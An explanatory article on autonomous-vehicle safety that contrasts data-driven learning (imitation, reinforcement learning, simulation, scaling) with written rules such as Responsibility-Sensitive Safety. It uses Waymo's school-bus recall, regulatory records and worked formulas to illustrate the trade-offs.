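# Data-driven learning versus explicit reasoning in autonomous driving safety

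## How self-driving systems are built and what is in dispute

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving a vehicle, with no human driver needed while it is on. The best-known examples are Waymo's robotaxis, which now carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an Alphabet company, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

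Most of what a self-driving car does in traffic comes from training rather than from rules engineers wrote line by line. Training adjusts the internal weights of a neural network until its output matches recorded driving or scores well in simulation. This has made the cars far more capable, but it has also made it much harder to predict from the design how a car will behave. Developers instead put cars on the road, find what went wrong, retrain and release again. The dispute is about how far they can rely on this process as a substitute for prediction.

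Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society whose standard J3016 grades driving automation by level. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which it collects crash reports. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake at the same time, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4 systems, which include driverless robotaxis, need no standby driver but work only in limited conditions. Level 5 systems have no such limits. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

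Those limited conditions, such as the roads, weather and speeds for which the makers designed the ADS, are its operational design domain. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the rule text of the state department that issues permits for these cars, also defines what should happen when a car leaves its domain or a part fails. The system or a person performs a "fallback" that either keeps the car driving under human control or brings it to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

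### A stopped school bus in a modular stack

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to NHTSA figures in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The rule is short and takes little judgement to obey, so it is a good example for tracing how a self-driving system handles a rule.

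A modular stack is a driving system built from separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, some of which may be learned. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the usual sequence, from sensing to control. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures shape and distance with laser light, and radar measures speed. Perception turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a stationary school bus ahead with its lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Prediction estimates what each object will do next, including whether a child might step out from behind the bus. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking.

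A written rule fits easily into the planner. Consider this one: "If a school bus has its arm out, stop short of it and stay there until the arm folds back." Engineers can read that rule, test it alone and show that the planner never outputs a plan that breaks it. But they can't guarantee that the planner will know when the arm is out, because that depends on a trained detector. If the detector misses the arm, the planner can follow the rule and still drive past the bus. Kapse notes that information is also lost between modules, since perception often passes on only a box and a class label, and the label "bus" doesn't include the position of the arm.

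Modules can also go wrong in combination. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for school buses were setting off again too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and moved. Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both reasonable aims, but the new predictions brought them into conflict and the system put the second first. Waymo did not disclose in the filing whether engineers had written the feature as a rule or trained it. The remedy was to prevent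 clearing the way from taking priority over staying stopped. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether this worked, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### The same bus in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. An early example is ALVINN, built in 1989, which passed a 30-by-32-unit camera image and a coarse laser range image through one hidden layer of 29 units to produce a steering direction. Engineers cannot write an explicit rule for when to stop into a simple network of this kind, so whether the car stops depends on what the network learned in training.

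In imitation learning, the model is trained to copy recorded human driving, so the car stops for the school bus because the people in the recordings did. One weakness is that people do not always stop. At one bus in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car and five other vehicles drove past the extended stop arms. Another weakness is that small errors compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that strays from what the human driver did enters states that are rare in its training data, where its next output is likely to be worse. For example, if the car rolls a metre too far and the stop arm leaves the camera's view, it is in a position that few recordings start from.

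Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its own actions, usually in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, for example. Developers can also add a written traffic rule as a penalty, such as one for passing a school bus with its stop arm extended. The penalty discourages the model from passing but doesn't rule it out. Even if the trained network stops every time in testing, no one can confirm from its weights that it always will.

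Few current systems are as simple as ALVINN. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many recent designs keep maps, lists of objects and predicted road occupancy inside the network. These designs count as end-to-end only because all their parts are trained together to produce the final path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design, in which training signals flow through the whole network but the model also outputs explicit objects, attributes and road elements that other software can check. The label is therefore less useful than knowing whether someone can state the condition "arm out" at some point between the camera and the brake, and enforce what follows from it.

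A safety envelope is a set of limits on distance, speed or braking that a separate check enforces on whatever the planner proposes. It can be used with either kind of design. Such a check can miss an illegal pass of a stopped school bus, because the road beside the bus is often clear and the path may respect every limit on distance and speed. Waymo stressed in its recall filing that collision avoidance remained fully functional while its cars were driving past stopped school buses. To enforce the law, a check needs its own information about the bus's stop arm. Waymo says that its onboard validation layer tests each proposed path against traffic laws as well as physics. It also calls that layer "AI-based", so the check appears to depend partly on training too.

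### What counts as a failure

"Learning from failures" covers at least five kinds of event, and they leave very different records behind.

A crash is the plainest event to learn from. NHTSA's order defines it as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, regardless of fault. The definition includes cases in which the automated car only contributed to somebody else's collision. Companies must report serious cases within five days. A crash yields a detailed record to learn from, but somebody may already have been hurt.

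A car can violate traffic law without hitting anything. If it illegally passes a school bus when no child is in the road, the federal order does not count this as a crash, and the violation becomes known only if a police officer, a camera on the bus or the company's own monitoring detects it. Since April 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for such violations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Violations are convenient for developers to work with because the law already defines the correct behavior.

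Near misses are less clearly defined, because someone has to decide how close counts. The same California rules require reports of hard braking, which will include some near misses but not those in which the car passes the bus without braking.

When a safety driver intervenes during testing, the developer knows that a trained person disliked what was about to happen, but has to guess what would have happened. California used to require companies to report every such "disengagement". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the state dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report only takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the automated driving system from driving reliably. The resulting data is cleaner but may miss cases where the system makes a dangerous choice without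 malfunctioning. For example, if a safety driver takes over because a learned planner is heading smoothly past a school bus's stop arm, the company could argue that it need not report the takeover because there was no obvious malfunction.

The remaining kind happens in simulation, where nobody is at risk and engineers can repeat an event thousands of times. How much can be learned from it depends on whether the test is open-loop, which compares a planned path with a recording, or closed-loop, which lets the plan move the car and the scene respond. In an open-loop test, a model that creeps forward at the bus deviates only slightly from the human's path, and the test never shows what the creeping leads to. A closed-loop test can show it if the simulation is realistic enough. Waymo (2026) builds part of its simulation with a generative "world model", a network that produces artificial camera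 and lidar images of events such as a car coming the wrong way. The company says its system masters complex scenarios in simulation long before meeting them on public roads, and it has also written that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive fully autonomously. Both statements can be true, and much of the disagreement is about how much simulation leaves out.

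A field failure is an unsafe or unlawful act by a deployed system on a public road, whether or not it harms anyone. The term includes violations, near misses and crashes that the system causes. It excludes takeovers by test drivers and anything that happens in simulation, so an objection to learning from field failures does not apply to learning from simulated crashes, however many there are.

Many of these failures occur in the long tail, the large set of situations that are each rare but together make up a material share of the risk. However, a February 2026 Tech Brew article on rare events in automated driving pointed out that school buses are relatively common, which makes trouble with them harder to attribute to a shortage of examples.

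### Where explicit reasoning can sit

Reasoning is explicit when people can read and dispute its steps. It can be built into several parts of a self-driving system, and its advocates disagree about where it belongs.

Engineers can write it into software, as a rule in the planner, a penalty in training or a limit in the safety envelope.

A model can also produce it as text while the car drives. A vision-language model takes in images and answers in words. Waymo uses one as a slow adviser alongside its faster driving network, because it found such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. The lane is physically passable, but the language model suggests that the car go another way. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera video and text and produces both language and a driving path. The text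 explaining what it is about to do is called its reasoning trace. At the bus, the trace might be "stop arm extended, children boarding, remain stopped", but experiments are needed to determine whether such a sentence affects the path.

A person may instead do the explicit reasoning remotely. Remote assistants answer a driverless car's questions or suggest a path, but unlike remote drivers, they do not steer or brake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes one such exchange in Austin. The car had stopped and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

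Lastly, analysts can do the reasoning before release, in a hazard analysis. They list the ways the car could cause harm, the circumstances that would lead to each, and whatever is supposed to prevent it. Functional safety covers hazards that begin with a broken part, while "safety of the intended functionality" covers those that arise when every part works as built but the design is inadequate. The recalled bus behaviour looks like the second kind. A hazard analysis usually feeds into a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

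### The two questions and the four views

There are four competing views on whether developers can use rules, common sense or causal reasoning to make a learned driving system safe without it first failing on public roads, and on what evidence a safety case for such a system should contain.

- Learn from fleet data: safety comes from driving at scale, finding what went wrong and retraining until it stops happening.
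- Write rules and prove properties: engineers should state in advance what safe driving is, and show that the car cannot break those rules while their assumptions hold.
- Give the car common sense and causal reasoning: no collection of examples will cover the long tail, so the system must work out what to do in situations it has never met.
- Argue safety before release: whatever is inside the car, its maker should have to justify putting it on the road, with evidence that others can examine.

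Companies mix these approaches. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi lean towards single end-to-end networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but they also claim humanlike reasoning for them. Motional, another robotaxi company, is working on the supply of data. Its chief executive says that less than 1% of what its fleet records is useful, and the company has built a machine-learning system to find that part. Waymo retrains continually on its own driverless miles and adds its validation layer on top. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He may well be right, but Waymo has not published the comparison behind that claim, and Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest record.

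Ed Olson, chief executive of May Mobility, is the clearest advocate of reasoning among the operators. He told Tech Brew that collecting rare cases is like a game of Pokémon that nobody finishes, whereas a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons can reason through a situation they have never seen. Nvidia's Alpamayo, a suite of models, simulation tools and datasets announced in January 2026, is meant to give carmakers a similar reasoning ability for their vehicles. The demand for a safety argument before release comes mainly from outside the companies. California now requires manufacturers seeking permits to submit a safety case. For light vehicles, they must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one.

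## The case for learning from fleet data

Supporters of learning from fleet data argue that nobody can list in advance everything that matters on a road, so they would rather have a model find it in recordings of real driving. Waymo says the industry once built a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or tracking cars, and that the collection became impossible to maintain at scale. It now prefers a few large models because this "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". A fleet can also spread lessons more widely than a human driver, who improves only their own driving after a near miss, because a company can put the lesson into every car with its next software release.

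Supporters disagree about how much to leave to a single neural network. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate". But every developer needs some way to use driving mistakes to improve its system.

### From a mistake to a new release

Developers need to catch a driverless car's mistakes even when nobody is hurt, such as when it pulls away from a stopped school bus a moment too early. Waymo does this mainly with the Critic, an AI model that reviews driving logs for unsafe or unlawful behaviour and for smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking. Riders and local residents report other problems.

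One early start isn't enough to tell whether the mistake was a fluke, so the next step is to search the logs for similar events. Waymo extracts the relevant recordings and sorts them with "auto-labelers", models that annotate data automatically. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an older Waymo paper, shows how such a search can work. The researchers trained a classifier on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative human-labelled examples to predict whether a recorded scene would end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove through it again in simulation. They then used it to rank 4 million recorded segments by difficulty and pulled out the hardest.

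Because the recordings show what the car did wrong but not the correct response, Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains on that. For the school bus, this would mean staying stopped until the stop arm folds back. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

The new version drives the flagged scenes in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. The new version also needs to drive scenes that the old one handled well, because retraining can unintentionally change other behaviour. A car that has learned to wait longer for school buses might start waiting behind parked coaches. Engineers call such a setback a regression, and Waymo's school bus recall involved one. Waymo says it releases a new version only after using its safety framework to confirm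 "the absence of unreasonable risk". It bases this decision on test results and expert judgement, but doesn't specify pass marks in its descriptions of the loop.

The loop can correct only the errors it detects. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework", but it builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model is poor at detecting stop arms, the car may pass the school bus and the Critic may not flag the error. Complaints from riders and residents are valuable partly because they don't depend on the model.

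### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Imitation learning has a simple objective. Let s be a situation, a the action the human driver took, and π(a | s) the probability that the model gives to that action. Training adjusts the model to maximise

average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of s and a.

If the model gives the human's action a probability of 90%, that example scores about −0.1. If it gives the action only 1%, the example scores about −4.6, so training heavily penalizes the model for treating actions people take as very unlikely.

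Every situation in this formula is one that a human driver got into. Nothing in it scores the model on situations that it would get itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain the consequence with a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the model's error rate per step in the human's situations, T the number of steps in a drive, and J the total cost of the drive, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

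J(model) ≤ J(human) + T²ε.

The square arises because the model could make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere unfamiliar and drive badly for all the remaining steps, which can number nearly T.

For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second takes 300 steps in half a minute. With an error rate of one in 10,000, isolated mistakes would add an expected cost of only 0.03, while the theorem's upper bound is 9. Over a full minute, the figures are 0.06 and 36. The bound describes the worst case, and a car that recovers easily will do much better. However, it cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because in some problems the cost grows with the square of T.

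Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, the model trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. With DAgger, the extra cost is about uTε, where T is the length of the drive, ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

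This result is probably the best theoretical argument for fleet data. Driverless cars record the situations that their own decisions lead to, which no amount of human driving can supply. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving but says its driverless mileage is now far greater. But DAgger has an expert label every situation the model visits, whereas Waymo's Critic selects events and software generates the corrections, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply to Waymo's system. DAgger also requires the model to make mistakes, which harmed no one in the two video games used to test it.

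Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the error of plain imitation can grow in proportion to T rather than its square if training uses the logarithmic score above, the same network acts at every step and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. But people don't drive so consistently, and when an expert's choices vary, the error can again grow with the square of T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error in some problems grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert and the physical system are both stable and smooth.

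These results describe the hardest cases, and ordinary tasks can be easier. Foster and colleagues trained a model to imitate an expert controlling a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, and found that the model's relative shortfall did not grow with longer runs. Driving may not be one of the easier tasks, however. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes from the exponential result that a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem. It studies two other remedies: having the model commit to several actions at a time, and collecting data away from the expert's usual path. Waymo had tried something close to the second remedy seven years earlier.

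### Practising recovery

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network took a top-down drawing of the scene, 80 metres on each side, and produced a path for the next two seconds. The drawing showed the map, the route and traffic lights, with other road users as boxes. Pure imitation was not good enough, even though the network did not have to do its own perception. On a narrow street, it would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

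To address this, the researchers altered the recorded paths. They kept the two ends of a path but shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up, which gave the model examples of recovering from an error. Some of the altered paths ran through other cars or off the road. The researchers kept these and added penalties for both outcomes, because the human recordings contained no collisions and the model needed examples of what to avoid. In a random half of the examples, they switched off the reward for imitation so that the model learned only from the other training signals.

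They compared five versions of the model in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle, pure imitation never recovered, while the full method always did. The full method hit a parked car in 10% of runs, while every other version hit it in about half. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car started too fast to steer around the obstacle. But behind a slow vehicle, the full method did worse than a simpler variant, and twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass.

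These tests were small, and the 20 parked-car runs covered only four places at five speeds each. Still, they show that a model can be taught to recover without having cars drift out of their lanes on public roads. The researchers later ran the model in a real car, although they said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

They also found that accuracy on recorded data can be a misleading measure of progress. On 10,000 recorded examples, the purely imitative model predicted the human's path more accurately than the full model, even though it drove much worse. A data loop therefore needs closed-loop tests, because a developer who chose releases by how closely they matched recordings would have picked the wrong model.

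### Rewarding safety as well as resemblance

Bansal and colleagues expected rare and highly interactive situations to need reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues took this up in 2022 with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They trained the model to maximise

expected total reward + λ × (average log π(a | s) over the human recordings).

The second part is the imitation objective, weighted by λ. The deliberately simple reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the model learned everything else about normal driving through imitation. The model learns from both signals in familiar situations, but relies on the reward in unfamiliar ones, where it has no human driving to copy.

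The researchers compared this combination with plain imitation, reinforcement learning alone, and a form of imitation called MGAIL that trains in closed loop. A failure was any ten-second scene in which the car collided or left the road. These are the results for models trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
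|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction in failures of more than 38%, from 4.21% to 2.59%, on the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method also drove less distance, which gave it fewer chances to collide with something. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

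Some of the failures may have been artifacts of the simulator, in which other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. If the car slowed down more than the human driver had, the vehicle behind would drive into it. This happened in 15 of the 40 failures of the combined method that the researchers examined. The reward also didn't cover traffic law. The model had learned lawful habits by imitation, but it still occasionally ran red lights. Adding penalties for breaking the law would help, but writing them requires some of the foresight that learning from fleet data is meant to make unnecessary.

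In the experiment, training on the hardest 10% of scenes generally worked better than training on everything, but training on only the hardest 1% made plain imitation worse. Models apparently need a lot of ordinary driving to learn what is normal, so companies that search their logs for rare events have a reason to keep ordinary scenes in their training data too.

Reinforcement learning is still less common than imitation in published research on end-to-end driving, according to Guan and colleagues. They see it mainly as a way to handle interaction and recovery from the model's own errors. Waymo now uses reinforcement learning in what it calls an "inner" loop, where the driving model receives rewards and penalties in simulation, while the "outer" loop brings in events from the road.

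### Larger models and more driving

The other reply to imitation's weaknesses is that early models were too small and were trained on too little data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 84 models of up to 118 million parameters. The training data covered 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers. Each model predicted the movements of up to eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

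Prediction error fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where C is the computing power spent on training, b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. To make the best use of ten times the computing power, the fitted exponents imply a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as much data. The best driving models were also roughly 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and correspondingly hungrier for examples. The researchers suspect that this is because recordings consist mostly of dull driving, such as going straight, so a model has to get through a great many of them to see the less common manoeuvres. If so, large fleets have a real advantage.

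Fleets can also learn from other people's driving. Models trained without the Waymo car's own path still learned to predict it, and ten miles of observing other road users helped about as much as two or three miles of direct demonstration. But Waymo's sensors collected all of this data, so it is unclear whether recordings from unrelated vehicles would be as useful.

The most important result for safety is that models trained with more compute had fewer failures in closed-loop simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to follow a route and had them drive for 30 seconds at a time among a mix of replayed and simulated road users. Earlier studies often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, but they compared models that differed in many ways at once, while these models differed only in scale.

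A "failure" in the experiment could be a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the results do not forecast crash rates. A cautious car could fail by waiting longer than the human did, and the paper does not report a separate curve for collisions. The failure rate also appeared to level off above zero. The researchers think this floor may reflect limited data and simplified inputs, in which case better data would lower it, but they could not rule out that some of it comes from unpredictability in traffic itself. They also caution that their experiments covered too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for driving performance. Scale clearly helps on average, but that average is dominated by going straight, so it is weak evidence of how well a car responds to a school bus with its stop arm out.

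### Failing where nobody gets hurt

Supporters of fleet data argue that a learned system can become safe without hand-written rules or common sense, and without first failing on the road, because it can fail in simulation instead. ChauffeurNet learned from synthetic collisions, and Lu and colleagues' model learned by trial and error in replayed traffic. Waymo's Critic now reviews tens of billions of simulated miles alongside the millions that the company's cars drive each week. In simulation, Waymo can put the car in front of a vehicle cutting across three motorway lanes, have the other traffic react to whatever the car does, and repeat the scene until the car handles it safely.

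Engineers can also turn one event on the road into many in simulation. After a car has yielded to another vehicle, they can replay the moment with the car going first to see whether that would have been safe. A near miss at a school bus could become many tests, with different speeds, lighting and children.

One objection to simulation is that a simulator contains only hazards that somebody has recorded or imagined. Recordings also show the scene only from where the car was. Waymo notes that methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

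Waymo's reply is its World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos rather than only on what Waymo's fleet recorded. Engineers can specify the car's actions, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The model can also convert dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, so a hazard that any driver has filmed could become a test.

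This answers a good part of the objection. The simulator no longer depends on what Waymo's cars have encountered, and it can fill in details that the engineer never thought to request. But somebody still had to think of including an elephant. The school bus failures are a harder case, because buses are common and easy to imagine, but engineers had apparently not foreseen how two pieces of software would interact. Simulation could have exposed the problem only if the tests kept the car waiting long enough at a bus and the Critic flagged setting off as a fault.

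A generated scene must also be realistic in the ways that affect driving. A convincing picture of a flood is of little use if the simulated lidar does not respond to water as a real sensor would, and a lorry that looks convincing can still brake unrealistically. Waymo published no accuracy figures with its World Model, though it says that internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Its competitor Waabi claims a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on its own test of whether its vehicle drives the same way in simulation as in reality. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove their simulators realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. She is right, but a test like Waabi's needs a real drive for comparison, which is hardest to obtain for the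 rare and dangerous scenes where simulation is most useful. Guan and colleagues list validating world models among the field's open problems.

Waymo concedes that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over" situations that driverless operation reveals, which implies that some failures will be discovered only on public roads. It argues that its cars already cause far less serious harm than human drivers, so delaying them until every failure has appeared in simulation would leave more people exposed to the greater danger of human driving.

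## The case for written rules of safe driving

Waymo accepts that some failures will be discovered only on public roads, but it seems possible to identify one important group beforehand. For example, engineers can use speed, reaction time and braking to calculate how far back a car must stay to stop in time. Engineers who favour written rules want to state such conditions in advance, prove that a car meeting them will avoid certain collisions, and then make sure the car meets them.

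The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers. They hoped regulators and the industry would adopt one set of rules, whatever driving software each company used.

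### The trouble with proof by mileage

The Mobileye researchers estimate that an hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 30 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

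Even 30 billion miles without a fatal accident would not prove that a system meets the permitted rate of fatal accidents. A system with twice that rate would still have about a 14% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident.

Software updates make matters worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count must start again after a single line of planning code changes, because the change may have introduced a new fault. This is too strict as a general rule, since engineers often know what a change can affect, but Waymo's school bus recall showed that they don't always.

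A company could drive the billions of miles in simulation instead, but it would then have to show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software, but the next version very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the simulator will miss the problem, even though it was accurate for the earlier version. Tests on a fixed list of scenarios have a similar weakness, because developers can end up tuning the car to those scenarios.

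Much of this argument depends on how safe the car has to be. For a car that merely matches human drivers, the same calculation gives 30 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago, although with more than one version of its software. The case for rules is strongest for someone who wants to know, before a car has driven very far, that it is far safer than human drivers.

### Five duties of a careful driver

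No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a motorway with traffic on every side, a driver can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves in. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The researchers took this standard from the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. They turned it into five rules, which in plain words are:

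- Stay far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes.
- Don't cut in so sharply that another driver has no time to react.
- Don't insist on your right of way when someone else fails to give it.
- Take care where something may be hidden from view.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) illustrates several of these rules with a driver who has priority at a clear junction but keeps a foot over the brake. Another car fails to yield, and then a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

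The mathematical version defines a safe distance along the road and a safe distance across it for each pair of road users. A situation is dangerous only when the gaps in both directions are shorter than the safe distances, and the required response depends on which gap became too short last. A car that has closed in on the one ahead must brake, and a car that drifts towards one beside it must stop drifting.

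The car calculates its response to every other road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the researchers chose rules that cannot conflict. If they had also required drivers to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a driver might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

### How far back is safe

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

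d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b_min. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max.

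The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming it is accelerating when the trouble starts. The third term is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car's minimum braking rate, b_min, is 6 instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres.

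The table shows how the gap changes with these two settings. The last column gives the most cars per hour that one lane could carry at this speed if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
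| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

The "safe" gap triples between the first row and the last, even though the speeds and the formula are the same in every row. A short gap keeps traffic moving but leaves less room for a wrong assumption. Suppose a car keeps the 22-metre gap, but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

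Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say does not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but does not set the values. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and keep very different distances.

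### What the proof covers

The proof starts with the rear car at a safe distance. If the gap later becomes too short, the car must brake once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped while the danger lasts. The formula makes the safe distance long enough that no collision can happen throughout this sequence, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

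*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked this argument using KeYmaera X, a program that verifies mathematical proofs about moving machines. It confirmed that RSS rules out collisions along the direction of the road, but the result does not extend to sideways movement.

A car that obeys RSS is guaranteed not to run into the car ahead as long as it perceives distances and speeds correctly, its brakes deliver at least b_min, and the car ahead neither brakes harder than b_max nor reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user obeyed all the rules, there would be no collisions. This shows that the rules are consistent with one another, but it cannot be used to predict what will happen among human drivers who break them.

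Some crashes remain possible even when the car obeys every rule. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS and need not have slowed down beforehand. A crash can also happen when the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment to reveal a stopped car. RSS allows the following car to assume that the vehicle ahead was keeping its own safe distance, so the following car may have no room to stop and no free lane to move into. It can then hit the stopped car even though neither of them has broken the rules.

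Errors in perception can also make the proof fail. The researchers list four kinds: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, misjudging an object's position or speed, and misinterpreting what it means. Even a small error in position can matter. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a vehicle has stopped in its lane 150 metres ahead. If the sensors misplace that vehicle by 5 metres, an error of just over 3%, they may put it at the side of the road, and the car will carry on when it should already be braking at 3 m/s².

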